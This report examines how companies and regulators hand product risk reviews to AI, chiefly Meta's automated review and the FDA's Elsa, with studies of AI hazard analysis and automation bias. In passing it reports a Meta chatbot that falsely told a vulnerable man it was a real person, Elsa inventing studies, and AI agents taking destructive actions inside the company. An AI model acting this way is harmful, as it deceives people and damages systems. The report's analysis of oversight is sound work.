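# Risks of delegating product safety assessments to AI reviewers

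## What is a product risk review, and how much of it has been given to AI?

A product risk review is a company's assessment, before launch, of what harm a new or changed product could cause and what the company must do about it. Reviews cover small changes far more often than whole new devices. A small change might be a new button in an app, a different default setting, or a new use for data the company already holds. Reviewers ask who will use the product, how someone could abuse it, which laws apply, and whether children will come across it. They then approve the launch, attach conditions to it, or send the team back to change the design.

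Until recently, people did almost all of this work. Companies have begun giving parts of it to AI reviewers, which are AI systems that identify risks, set requirements or approve launches. Regulators are adopting AI too, and the US Food and Drug Administration has an AI tool for its staff. Much of the public record is about Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where an AI system now assesses most product changes before any person does.

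### What reviewers look for

Traditionally, reviewers come from several disciplines. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the US advocacy group EPIC, say that reviews usually cover legal, ethical, privacy and cybersecurity risks. They argue that a reviewer also has to understand the social setting, including people the product affects who never chose to use it and uses its makers did not have in mind. One of their examples is the Facebook advertising system that let advertisers target housing adverts by racial group. The system worked correctly, and the harm came from how landlords could use it.

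Product testing checks whether a product works as its makers intended, such as whether a page loads or a payment goes through. A risk review examines what happens to people when the product does work, so a feature can pass every test and still deserve to fail its review.

Meta used to run its reviews roughly this way. According to its *Privacy Progress Update* covering 2024, a team of privacy experts from different functions evaluated a project's risks and decided what had to change before launch. They worked from eight stated expectations, for instance that a product should collect the minimum amount of data and keep it only as long as necessary. Disagreements went to product and policy leadership and ultimately to the chief executive. A later technical check compared the finished code with the review's decisions.

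Product risk review is easy to confuse with moderation of users' posts because Meta is automating both. A moderator judges an existing post against existing rules, and the user can appeal, while a risk reviewer judges the system that handles all posts. In November 2026 Meta stated that its newest moderation systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more real violations. Employees, meanwhile, called the shift to AI a mess, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), which cites reporting by The Guardian. Neither claim carries over to product launches, because moderators see huge numbers of similar cases and an appeal can expose a mistake within days, whereas a launch happens once and its harm may take months to show.

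### How a review goes wrong

A review can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through a harmful product or change, like a garage passing a car with worn-out brakes at its annual inspection. A false alarm flags or blocks a harmless one. For a given quality of reviewer, a stricter threshold produces fewer false approvals but more false alarms. False alarms are also easier to notice, because the product team will complain about them the same day. A false approval goes unnoticed until someone gets hurt, and perhaps even after that if nobody traces the injury back to the launch.

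Using a machine can lead people to make new kinds of errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, as when a driver takes every turn the satnav suggests and stops reading road signs. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less because one assumes it is working, as when the owner of a swimming pool stops testing the water because the automatic chlorinator has never failed.

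Both habits lead to mistakes, which researchers sort by what the machine did. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice from a machine, as when a driver turns into a one-way street because the satnav pointed that way. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a letter goes out with "form" for "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it. Omission errors seem the bigger worry in a product risk review, because a human colleague can dispute the risks an AI reviewer lists but may not notice one it leaves out.

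### Four degrees of delegation

How much room there is for such mistakes depends on how much of the job the company hands over.

- AI fills in forms. The system gathers facts about the project and completes the paperwork, and people do all the judging.
- AI advises a person. The system identifies risks and proposes requirements, or drafts the whole assessment, but nothing launches until a person approves. The software company DataGrail sells a tool of this type. It ranks a client's risks and generates a privacy impact assessment for a human to approve, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks*.
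- AI decides and people audit a sample. The launch goes ahead on the system's decision, and someone checks a selection of cases, usually afterwards.
- AI decides alone. Nobody looks unless something goes wrong.

Real systems mix these approaches. A company may let software decide routine cases and send unusual ones to a panel of experts. Much then depends on routing, the step that determines whether a case gets an automatic answer or goes to a person. The common term "first pass" means only that an AI assesses the case before any person does. What follows could be careful human approval, an occasional audit or nothing.

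### Meta's change of system

Meta's current review process grew out of a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. Meta's *Investing in Privacy* (2024) put the average at 1,200 products, features and data practices reviewed a month. A year later, Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, gave a figure of 1,400 in *Reflecting on Meta’s $8 Billion Investment in Privacy* (2025).

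In February 2025, in an early public sign of change, the news site The Information reported that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority over decisions to delay launches. EMARKETER later picked up the report. In March, Protti told staff in an internal post that the company was "empowering product teams".

On 31 May 2025, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of all its risk assessments. They drew on internal documents obtained by the US broadcaster NPR. According to a company slide, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, gets an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which names the areas of risk and the related requirements. The team verifies that it has met those requirements before launching.

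Some projects still got human review, such as those that involved new risks or where the team wanted more feedback. But human review was no longer the default, and the product team decided when to use it. Under the old process, an update could not go out to billions of users until the risk assessors approved it. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and what the company calls integrity, which includes violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Users in the European Union might see less change, because Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and data for the EU.

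Several current and former employees told NPR they thought this was unwise. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch products.

Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for novel and complex issues. It said it audits the decisions its automated systems make on projects no human has assessed. In a statement to Fortune, Meta said "technology" brings consistency and predictability to low-risk decisions, but it neither confirmed nor denied NPR's details (Burleigh, 2025, *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI to review privacy*).

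Meta went further about a week later, after British internet-safety campaigners wrote to the UK regulator, Ofcom, to object to the plan. "We are not using AI to make decisions about risk," a spokesperson said in The Guardian's *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI* (2025). The spokesperson said Meta's experts had built a tool that helps teams identify when legal and policy requirements apply to a product. Rob Sherman, a senior policy executive at Meta, made the same case on LinkedIn that month. According to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*, he said the tool flags requirements and mainly saves experts time.

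Meta then cut jobs in its risk organisation. In October 2025 Protti told staff there that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process, and so needed fewer people in some areas. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that, according to his memo, technology could now handle many routine risk decisions and people could concentrate on complex and high-impact work. Protti did not say how many jobs would go. *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025) cites the New York Times's figure of more than 100, and the newspaper's sources said that most of those leaving had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. According to the same article, AI at that time reviewed low-risk updates, which people audited later, while people still reviewed anything of high or novel risk.

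Meta gave its own full account in March 2026 in Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, which describes a programme that now covers privacy, safety and security, "with AI at its core". The system fills in documentation, shows the requirements that apply, and scans proposals and code for problems during development. AI does the first pass in most cases. Experts check its accuracy, oversee the system and focus on novel and high-impact cases. Protti's stated goal is a culture in which manual processes are the fallback rather than the default.

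### Where the accounts conflict

In June 2025 Meta was not using AI to make decisions about risk. By October technology was handling routine risk decisions, and by March 2026 AI was doing a first pass in most cases. Some of this difference may reflect real change over those nine months, but some probably comes from how the process was described.

Suppose the tool produces a list of requirements and the product team confirms that it has met them. The list then determines which risks anyone considers. If it omits a requirement on teenagers' location data, the team can truthfully confirm that it has met every requirement shown, and the feature launches without expert review. The tool has in effect made the decision for that feature. On this reading, NPR and Meta were describing the same system, and the June denial was accurate only in the narrow sense that a person gave the final confirmation,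 which offers little reassurance. Nothing Meta has published confirms this reading or rules it out.

The 90% figure and the phrase "low-risk" can both be true, since most changes at a large software company are minor and nine in ten could plausibly carry little risk. It matters who or what applies that label, because it is applied before anyone has examined the project properly, and under the process on the slide much of the information for that judgement came from the team that wanted to launch. The sensitive areas are harder to reconcile with Meta's reply. However, a plan to automate some youth reviews does not strictly contradict the company, because a trivial change to a feature for teenagers could still count as low-risk. The public record does not show whether Meta went ahead in those areas.

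It is also unclear how much of this is AI at all. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, a commentary for compliance professionals, pointed out that the known parts of the October memo mention automation but never artificial intelligence. Meta's descriptions suggest a mixture. Its update on 2024 mentioned a decision framework that automated reviews by drawing on past reviews of similar projects. The later edition, Meta's *Privacy progress update*, describes hundreds of reusable internal requirements, such as deleting a user's data within a certain period when the user asks. Senior experts decide on new products that no requirement covers, and their decisions become new requirements.

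The split between rules and models matters because they fail differently. A fixed rule might attach the location-data requirements whenever a team ticks the box for location data. The rule is consistent and an auditor can read it, but if the team forgets to tick the box, the requirements aren't attached. A language model that reads the team's own description might still detect the location data, but might miss it in another project that describes it differently.

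Meta has disclosed much more about a related system, which shows what such a mixture can look like. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, software that approves changes to the company's code without waiting for a human reviewer. A change must first satisfy fixed rules about who or what wrote it and which files it touches. A machine-learning model then scores how likely it is to cause problems in live products, and only changes below a set threshold go on. Finally, a language model reads the code, and RADAR approves it only if the model places every change in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Engineers later reversed these changes at a third of the rate for other code, and the changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth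 of the rate.

RADAR only takes changes that already look safe, so its rates would be lower even if the automated reading of the code added nothing. Code review also looks mainly for faults in the code, while a risk review has to consider whether code that works could cause harm. The comparison is useful mostly for showing that Meta can count outcomes and publish them.

Protti writes of faster, more accurate product risk reviews and "dramatically better outcomes", but gives no figures. Meta has not released rates of false approvals or false alarms for the AI or the human reviewers it replaced. It also hasn't disclosed how many automated decisions it audits, how it picks them, what the audits find, or how often product teams ask for a human when they don't have to. Even the degree of delegation is uncertain. "Double checking" could mean that the AI advises an expert who looks at each case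 before launch, or that the AI decides and experts audit a sample afterwards. Meta's statements in 2025 fit the second arrangement better, and the wording of March 2026 fits either.

Other leaked internal figures show a rise in incidents at Meta, but they are weak evidence that automated risk review caused it. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), described a much wider plan to hand employees' daily work to AI, with two rounds of layoffs. In May 2026, hours before the first round, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. The first went ahead the next day and cut 10% of staff. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, gives figures from the documents. In a year, changes to Meta's code rose by 220%, new or updated features reaching users rose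 by 36%, and major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%. Incidents therefore grew only slightly faster than features, and the summary mentions them alongside destructive actions by AI agents working inside the company, which have nothing to do with whether a review approved a launch.

### The case for automating

The most obvious argument for using AI is the volume of reviews. Meta's monthly average rose from 1,200 to 1,800 in its latest update, though some of that rise may come from a wider scope, since the newer figure covers all risk reviews and the older one only privacy reviews. Protti writes that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. Adams and colleagues report that code changes per developer also rose, by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI assistance, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.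 Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI because people can only do so much in a given time, but she also wanted humans to check it. If she is right about how much people can do, the realistic alternative to an initial review by AI may be a rushed one by a person.

Consistency is a second benefit. Two reviewers can treat the same feature differently. Hundreds of data-protection laws around the world keep changing, and software can check every project against all of them. Pressure to make reviews more consistent predates the current AI systems. Meta's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) lists consistency and greater use of technology among the areas where an outside assessor thought the programme could improve.

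But a consistent reviewer also repeats its mistakes. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji argue that a model trained on Meta's past decisions would learn Meta's past tolerance for harm, and would approve whatever resembles an earlier bad launch. They also claim that AI cannot identify new risks at all because it only replicates patterns, but that question is better settled by testing than by argument. Their point about inherited tolerance is stronger because it applies to any system that reuses old decisions, including one made entirely of fixed rules.

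Earlier detection may be the best argument for using AI in these reviews. A review just before launch finds problems when the team has finished building and wants to ship. A system that scans proposals and code during development can find the same problems while they are still easy to fix. A company can get this benefit without removing anyone from the decision, since a tool that only fills in forms and gives advice can scan just as early.

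Human review also has a poor record in places. Krieger told NPR that some self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He meant forms that product teams complete about their own work, so his criticism applies to Meta's new questionnaire at least as much as to the old process. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji recount a worse failure, by people who are supposed to catch such risks. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, along with its chief ethicist, approved an internal policy document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children.

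## How well do AI systems judge product risk?

The obvious way to judge an AI reviewer is to have it review the same product launches as the people it replaces and compare what each misses. Meta has not published such a comparison. The closest public tests come from engineering and medicine, where safety teams use written methods for finding hazards and researchers can compare an AI system's list of hazards with one from experts.

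Several of these tests use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). An analyst lists each way a product or process could fail, called a failure mode, along with its causes and effects. With a hammer, losing one's grip is a failure mode, a slippery handle is a cause, and a broken toe is an effect. The analyst then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe, how likely, and how hard to detect it is. A slipping hammer might get 6, 3 and 5. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number, here 90 out of a possible 1,000, and the team addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

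Language models have so far been better at thinking of failures than at scoring them.

### Tests on hazard analysis

*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, 2024) reports an early test that is now mostly of historical interest. In November 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 about six consumer products, including window blinds, hammers and fire extinguishers. They requested failure modes, a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) table, remedies, and advice for designers, users and regulators. Thirteen product safety professionals returned 24 assessments of the answers.

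In 79% of the assessments, the experts rated the list of failure modes good or better for completeness. They thought much less of the scores, and 70% rated the likelihood numbers poor or fair. One expert noticed that the list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, a major component that needs regular outside inspection. Some of the advice was silly, such as keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use dry-erase markers. The model also calculated that a person 150 cm tall standing on a 3 cm strawberry would be 153 cm tall, without accounting for the strawberry being crushed.

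The experts' ratings are opinions about quality, and nobody counted the hazards ChatGPT found and missed. The experts knew they were reading ChatGPT's work and had no human analysis to rate alongside it. The researchers had also picked products with a history of recalls, so the model could have done fairly well by repeating publicised dangers. Judging a current model by one from 2023 would also be a mistake.

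In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that automatically draws up radiotherapy plans for cancer patients. Experts had already analysed it twice, and the larger analysis listed 290 possible failure modes. Members of a new team of medical physicists, engineers and developers each chose one of four language models and used it to look for failures the earlier experts had missed.

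The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team threw out 44 as meaningless or irrelevant, a false-alarm rate of 23%, and another 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that neither expert analysis had listed. Most were minor, with an average risk priority number of 36. Only three passed the high-risk threshold of 125, and all three were about responsibility. In the worst, with a score of 360, users skip a quality check because they assume the software has already done it. Clinical users at two South African centres agreed that this could happen but said their own procedures made it unlikely.

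It is debatable whether that top result is new. The earlier experts had also listed a missed quality check, which they blamed on too much trust in the automated plan. Nair and colleagues count theirs as new because it stems from confusion about who does what. Still, 79 is a good number of additions to two careful analyses.

The test can't show how many of the 290 known failure modes the models would have found by themselves, because the team removed known ones from the list. A company doesn't need that number if AI will only advise its experts, but it's the most important number if AI will decide alone, because it is the best guide to what the AI would miss. The models also had expert help, as people who knew the software well wrote the prompts, and one of them supplied the user manual.

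The models also did poorly at scoring. They gave the 79 failure modes an average severity of 7.3, against the experts' 4.1, and an average risk priority number of 110, about three times the experts' figure. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher number when two models scored the same failure differently. But one of the experts in the 2023 test also complained that ChatGPT rated failures as too severe and too common. If a company used scores like these for routing, many harmless changes would go to human reviewers, and the company would be under pressure to raise the threshold until they no longer did.

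Only one of these comparisons measured both misses and false alarms for people and machines. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with human inspectors at finding usability defects, which make a product confusing or awkward to use. The inspectors found 57% of the defects, Gemini 43% and ChatGPT 41%. About 8% of the problems the inspectors reported were false alarms, compared with 17% for Gemini and 18% for ChatGPT.

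The inspectors alone missed more than 40% of the defects. Together, they and Gemini found 84%, and only about 16% of the defects appeared on both lists. This strongly supports adding an AI reviewer to a human one but gives little support for replacing the human, at least with 2025 models. However, a defect such as a confusing menu is very different from a danger to children.

*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT analysed products such as electric scooters and car seats and named some failure modes that human analysts had missed. People remained responsible for checking and ranking the failure modes. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone, using two methods for analysing how the parts of a system interact. Both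 models' analyses had weaknesses, but ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive.

### Dangers outside the question

In the FMEA tests, people asked the models for hazards in general. A company may ask its AI reviewer something narrower, such as whether a feature meets the requirements for location data. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) found that a narrow task can make a model leave out dangers it would otherwise mention.

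Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans, each containing a lung nodule (a small lump) and something much more urgent, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When Shin then asked the same models for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Because 91% of their answers contained the requested work-up, an evaluation that marked only the nodule would have given them high scores.

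More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 omitted the urgent finding every time, although technical failures left only nine usable pairs of answers for this comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always omitted it too. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, reporting the finding in at least 83% of cases, and in 96% even when the instructions forbade it to mention anything but the nodule. Language models can therefore avoid this problem, but a company can't assume that its own model does.

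In one version of the test, the instruction was to report the nodule and nothing else, and all four of the original models omitted the urgent finding every time. It is fair to say that they were only following instructions. That explanation is weak when the request is for an ordinary work-up, since any patient would expect a doctor examining a nodule to mention a collapsed lung. Doctors also fail in this way. Shin cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out melanoma.

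The form of the question mattered too. With a single narrow question, the models wrote very short answers and almost never mentioned the danger. With three questions about the nodule, they wrote longer answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the danger 88% of the time, but the OpenAI models still never did. A review form with narrow questions and short answer boxes looks like a bad design on this evidence.

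Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model read each case along with the first model's report and looked for critical omissions. The second model recovered the urgent finding in all 24 cases and raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 cases that contained no such danger.

The scan descriptions came from templates that stated the danger plainly, and two language models graded the answers. In a product risk review, the reviewer usually has to infer the danger from a description of a feature. The second model's perfect record therefore probably overstates how well it would assess a real launch.

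People also find omissions harder to catch than fabrications. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026), an article about clinical AI, points out that a reader can check a false statement against its source, but citations don't show what a summary left out. The article reports that no large study was known to have measured the effect of such omissions in clinical tools.

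### The same case twice

A reviewer that handles thousands of cases also has to give the same answer to the same case, and accuracy on a single try doesn't show whether it does. Suppose a company tests its AI reviewer on 100 past launches and it judges 97 correctly. The company then runs each launch nine more times, with small changes to the wording, and finds that the reviewer was right all ten times on only 85. The other 12 launches it first judged correctly were partly luck, since it got each of them wrong at least once in the later runs.

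The single-try figure is enough to estimate the number of errors. At Meta's 1,800 reviews a month, a reviewer that is right 97% of the time would get 54 wrong. The consistency figure matters for two other reasons.

A correct answer in testing is weaker evidence of an AI reviewer's reliability than it seems. In a company's test, the reviewer might catch a feature that exposes teenagers' locations, but it might still miss the same feature when another team describes it in different words.

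The second reason is that teams can try again. Suppose a harmful change has an independent 20% chance of approval each time a team submits it. If the team submits it five times with small edits, the chance that at least one version is approved is 67%. A human reviewer would probably remember the project by the third attempt, but an AI reviewer won't unless the company has given it a record of earlier submissions.

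Averages can hide this kind of instability. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, an AI judge scored every answer five times, covering 9,045 answers from each of three models. Each model's average score varied by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, but between 10% and 14% of the individual answers did not get the same score every time. Some of those changes may have been tiny, since the judge gave marks rather than a yes or no. But a company that tracked only its AI reviewer's overall approval rate could see a steady rate while decisions on individual products kept changing.

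*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, warns that a single request to list hazards often produces inconsistently structured output, which doesn't suit safety engineering. Setting a model to give its most probable answer removes much of the variation in its responses to identical text, but none of the variation caused by two teams describing the same feature differently.

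### Elsa at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, a language model, across the agency on 2 June 2025. Elsa advises the people who review drugs and medical devices but does not approve products. FDA commissioner Marty Makary had set a deadline of 30 June, according to FDA's announcement. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) reported that Elsa's early tasks included summarising reports of harm from drugs and writing code for databases.

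Later that month Jeremy Walsh, then FDA's chief AI officer, told an industry meeting that Elsa "can't hallucinate", or make things up. *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (RAPS, 2025) reports that he then limited the claim to cases where staff used Elsa on a library of documents and the system forced it to cite them. Otherwise it could hallucinate like any other language model. Even the narrower claim goes too far, because a model can cite a real document and still describe it wrongly.

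In July 2025, three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One source said that anything staff lacked time to double-check was unreliable, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. The health department, FDA's parent body, said CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. Three employees' accounts can't establish how often Elsa made such mistakes, and the replies Engadget quoted don't include an error rate.

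FDA released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May 2026 and had by then switched the underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). FDA also merged more than 40 sources of applications and other data into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it. Reviewers previously gave Elsa documents, but now they can ask it a question and it searches the agency's data for them.

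FDA says that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation", but its announcement gives no accuracy figures and does not explain how the experts do this. The new arrangement also makes omissions harder to notice. Reviewers who have gathered the documents themselves may notice if a summary leaves out a worrying trial, but those who ask Elsa see only what it retrieved. Requiring Elsa to cite sources helps against invented studies, which were the subject of the complaints in 2025, but does not reveal studies that it leaves out.

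FDA officials said in 2026 that AI was not making regulatory decisions, though they would not rule it out for the future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). The law firm also reports that Makary said AI was helping to identify low-risk facilities for a trial of one-day inspections. If the AI wrongly routes a factory to the low-risk group and nobody corrects it, inspectors may spend too little time there to find its problems. The official who signs off on the inspection still makes the regulatory decision, but the AI has influenced how much evidence that official gets.

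Several of the people behind Elsa have since left. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh has also left (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Makary's successor, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, called AI a top priority and then resigned, effective 4 December. His replacement is Sara Brenner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). In September, the FDA appointed Jared Seehafer as its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI (Edwards, 2026, *Jared Seehafer Named FDA Deputy Commissioner for Tech & AI*).

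Elsa appears to still be in use. On a web page updated in November, the FDA (2026) states that it uses AI tools to help its employees, though it now calls the technology "Super Intelligence" under an executive order. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies that month. With so many vacancies, a promise that people will verify everything is less reliable.

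### Can a system that learns from the past find new risks?

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, in their article for EPIC, argue that the whole approach is unsound however well a model scores. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI recognises patterns in its training data and repeats them.
2. A major purpose of a risk assessment is to identify new risks, which those patterns do not contain.
3. So AI cannot identify new risks.
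4. Meta's past reviews approved harmful products.
5. So an AI reviewer that learns from those reviews will approve similar products.

The first premise is true if it means only that a language model learns from patterns in text. The conclusion in step 3 requires the stronger claim that a model can only repeat risks someone has already identified in the product. The radiotherapy test counts against that claim, because the models named 79 failure modes that two expert analyses of the same software had not listed, and experts judged them relevant. In Shin's test, Claude Opus 4.8 raised the danger against its instructions, which is also hard to reconcile with the view that a model just gives the expected answer.

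The risks in these tests were not really new, as EPIC could point out. For example, having nobody assigned to check is an old kind of failure that turned up in new software. But most of the risks a product review has to find are old kinds of failure in new products. EPIC's own example, Facebook's housing adverts, involved racial discrimination, which long predates Facebook. None of these tests involved a kind of harm that nobody had described before, so whether AI could find one remains open. Human reviewers may not be good at it either.

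As stated, then, step 3 is false. The evidence supports a more modest criticism, which is that models miss many problems that people find.

The argument about lax precedents doesn't depend on step 3. A reviewer can notice a risk and still consider it acceptable because the company accepted it last time. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji assume that Meta's system learns from its old decisions, which fits the decision framework Meta has described.

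In tests, off-the-shelf language models have tended to rate risks too high, so a company that deploys one will get complaints about false alarms. The natural fix is to adjust the model until its scores match the company's earlier decisions. This removes false alarms if those decisions were sound, but makes the model too lenient if they were lax. Either way, the AI now agrees with the company's experts, so the company can only tell which has happened by checking the model against something other than its own approvals, such as injuries, complaints or recalls. *RECALL-MM* (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) compiles US recall records for this sort of risk analysis, though records for consumer goods won't be much help in assessing a change to an app.

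Some of the laxity EPIC describes has little to do with AI. Any reviewer, human or AI, that faithfully applied Meta's chatbot policy would have approved romantic conversations with children. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji make the same point, writing that company leaders set such policies and cannot hand responsibility for them to an AI.

Their point about social context is harder to answer. They describe "Big Sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that exchanged flirtatious messages with a man who had cognitive difficulties. It told him it was a real person and gave him an address in New York, and he died after a fall on his way to meet it. The chatbot had a realistic photo and a blue tick that usually marks an authenticated account. It appeared in the part of the app where people message each other, and a warning that it was an AI disappeared after a few messages. A reviewer asked only whether the chatbot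 displayed a warning would have answered yes, and one who considered the tick, the photo or the placement of the warning separately might have approved each of them. The danger came from the combination of these features and from who might be using the chatbot.

How much this counts against AI depends on where the missing context is. In the 2023 test, experts complained that ChatGPT treated household products as if people used them at work, and made users rather than manufacturers responsible for avoiding sharp edges. Better models and fuller instructions might well fix that. In the radiotherapy study, the clinical users knew which checks their hospitals already made and which mistakes worried them in practice, such as exporting the wrong plan. A company can write some of that knowledge down, and an AI reviewer can read far more of it than a person has time for. But the AI reviewer will not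 have information that nobody has recorded, and in a system like Meta's, much of what it reads comes from the team that wants to launch the product.

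## Why do people check less once a machine has judged?

Organisations that use AI usually promise that people will check its work, and an AI reviewer's omissions would matter less if those people reliably caught them. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people check machines, mostly with simulated flying, because cockpits were already heavily automated. People who had a machine monitoring for problems missed some that people without one caught, even when the researchers had warned them that the machine made mistakes.

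People check less partly because their attention drifts away from anything that rarely needs it. They may also be making a sensible choice, since checking a machine that is nearly always right usually wastes their time.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates these experiments and concerns industrial plants where computers had taken over the controls. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including making sure that the automation works.

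People are bad at monitoring. Studies of vigilance have found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. A traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers could likewise tick a compulsory sign-off box on an AI assessment without noticing what the assessment says.

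She also thought that some monitoring was impossible in principle. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, so the person can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Her argument applies only partly to product risk reviews. Software can check a project against the law faster than anyone, but a human reviewer may have hours or days to decide, and may be better than the AI at some of the work, as the human inspectors were in the usability test.

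People also lose skills they don't practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would never gain those skills. Yet taking over when the automation fails requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

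Meta's goal of making manual processes the fallback faces this problem. A fallback needs people who have done enough reviews to be good at them, and the layoffs in Meta's risk organisation removed some of those people.

### Experiments with simulated flying

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

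After about 20 minutes, people whose system performed steadily were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose system's performance varied. Some of the steady systems were consistently poor, so a good track record may not fully explain the difference. Predictability also seems to matter, perhaps because a system that keeps changing gives people a reason to keep checking.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. This result is more encouraging than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, but the sessions lasted only half an hour, and simulated systems usually fail far more often than real ones.

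A stronger test compares people who have a machine's help with people who don't. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes such an experiment with 80 students. Each used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a map showed the aircraft passing a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Everything they needed to check the aid was on the same screen.

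Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Commission errors were even more common than these omission errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them contradicted every one. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, although that could be because they were checking and so noticed more failures.

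Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. Skitka's figures imply that the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. That is a net benefit if every event matters equally, but a net loss if an error on one of the 12 does twice as much harm as an ordinary error. A company that adopts an AI reviewer could end up worse off if the launches the AI misjudges are the unusual ones that do the most harm.

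### Does a second person help?

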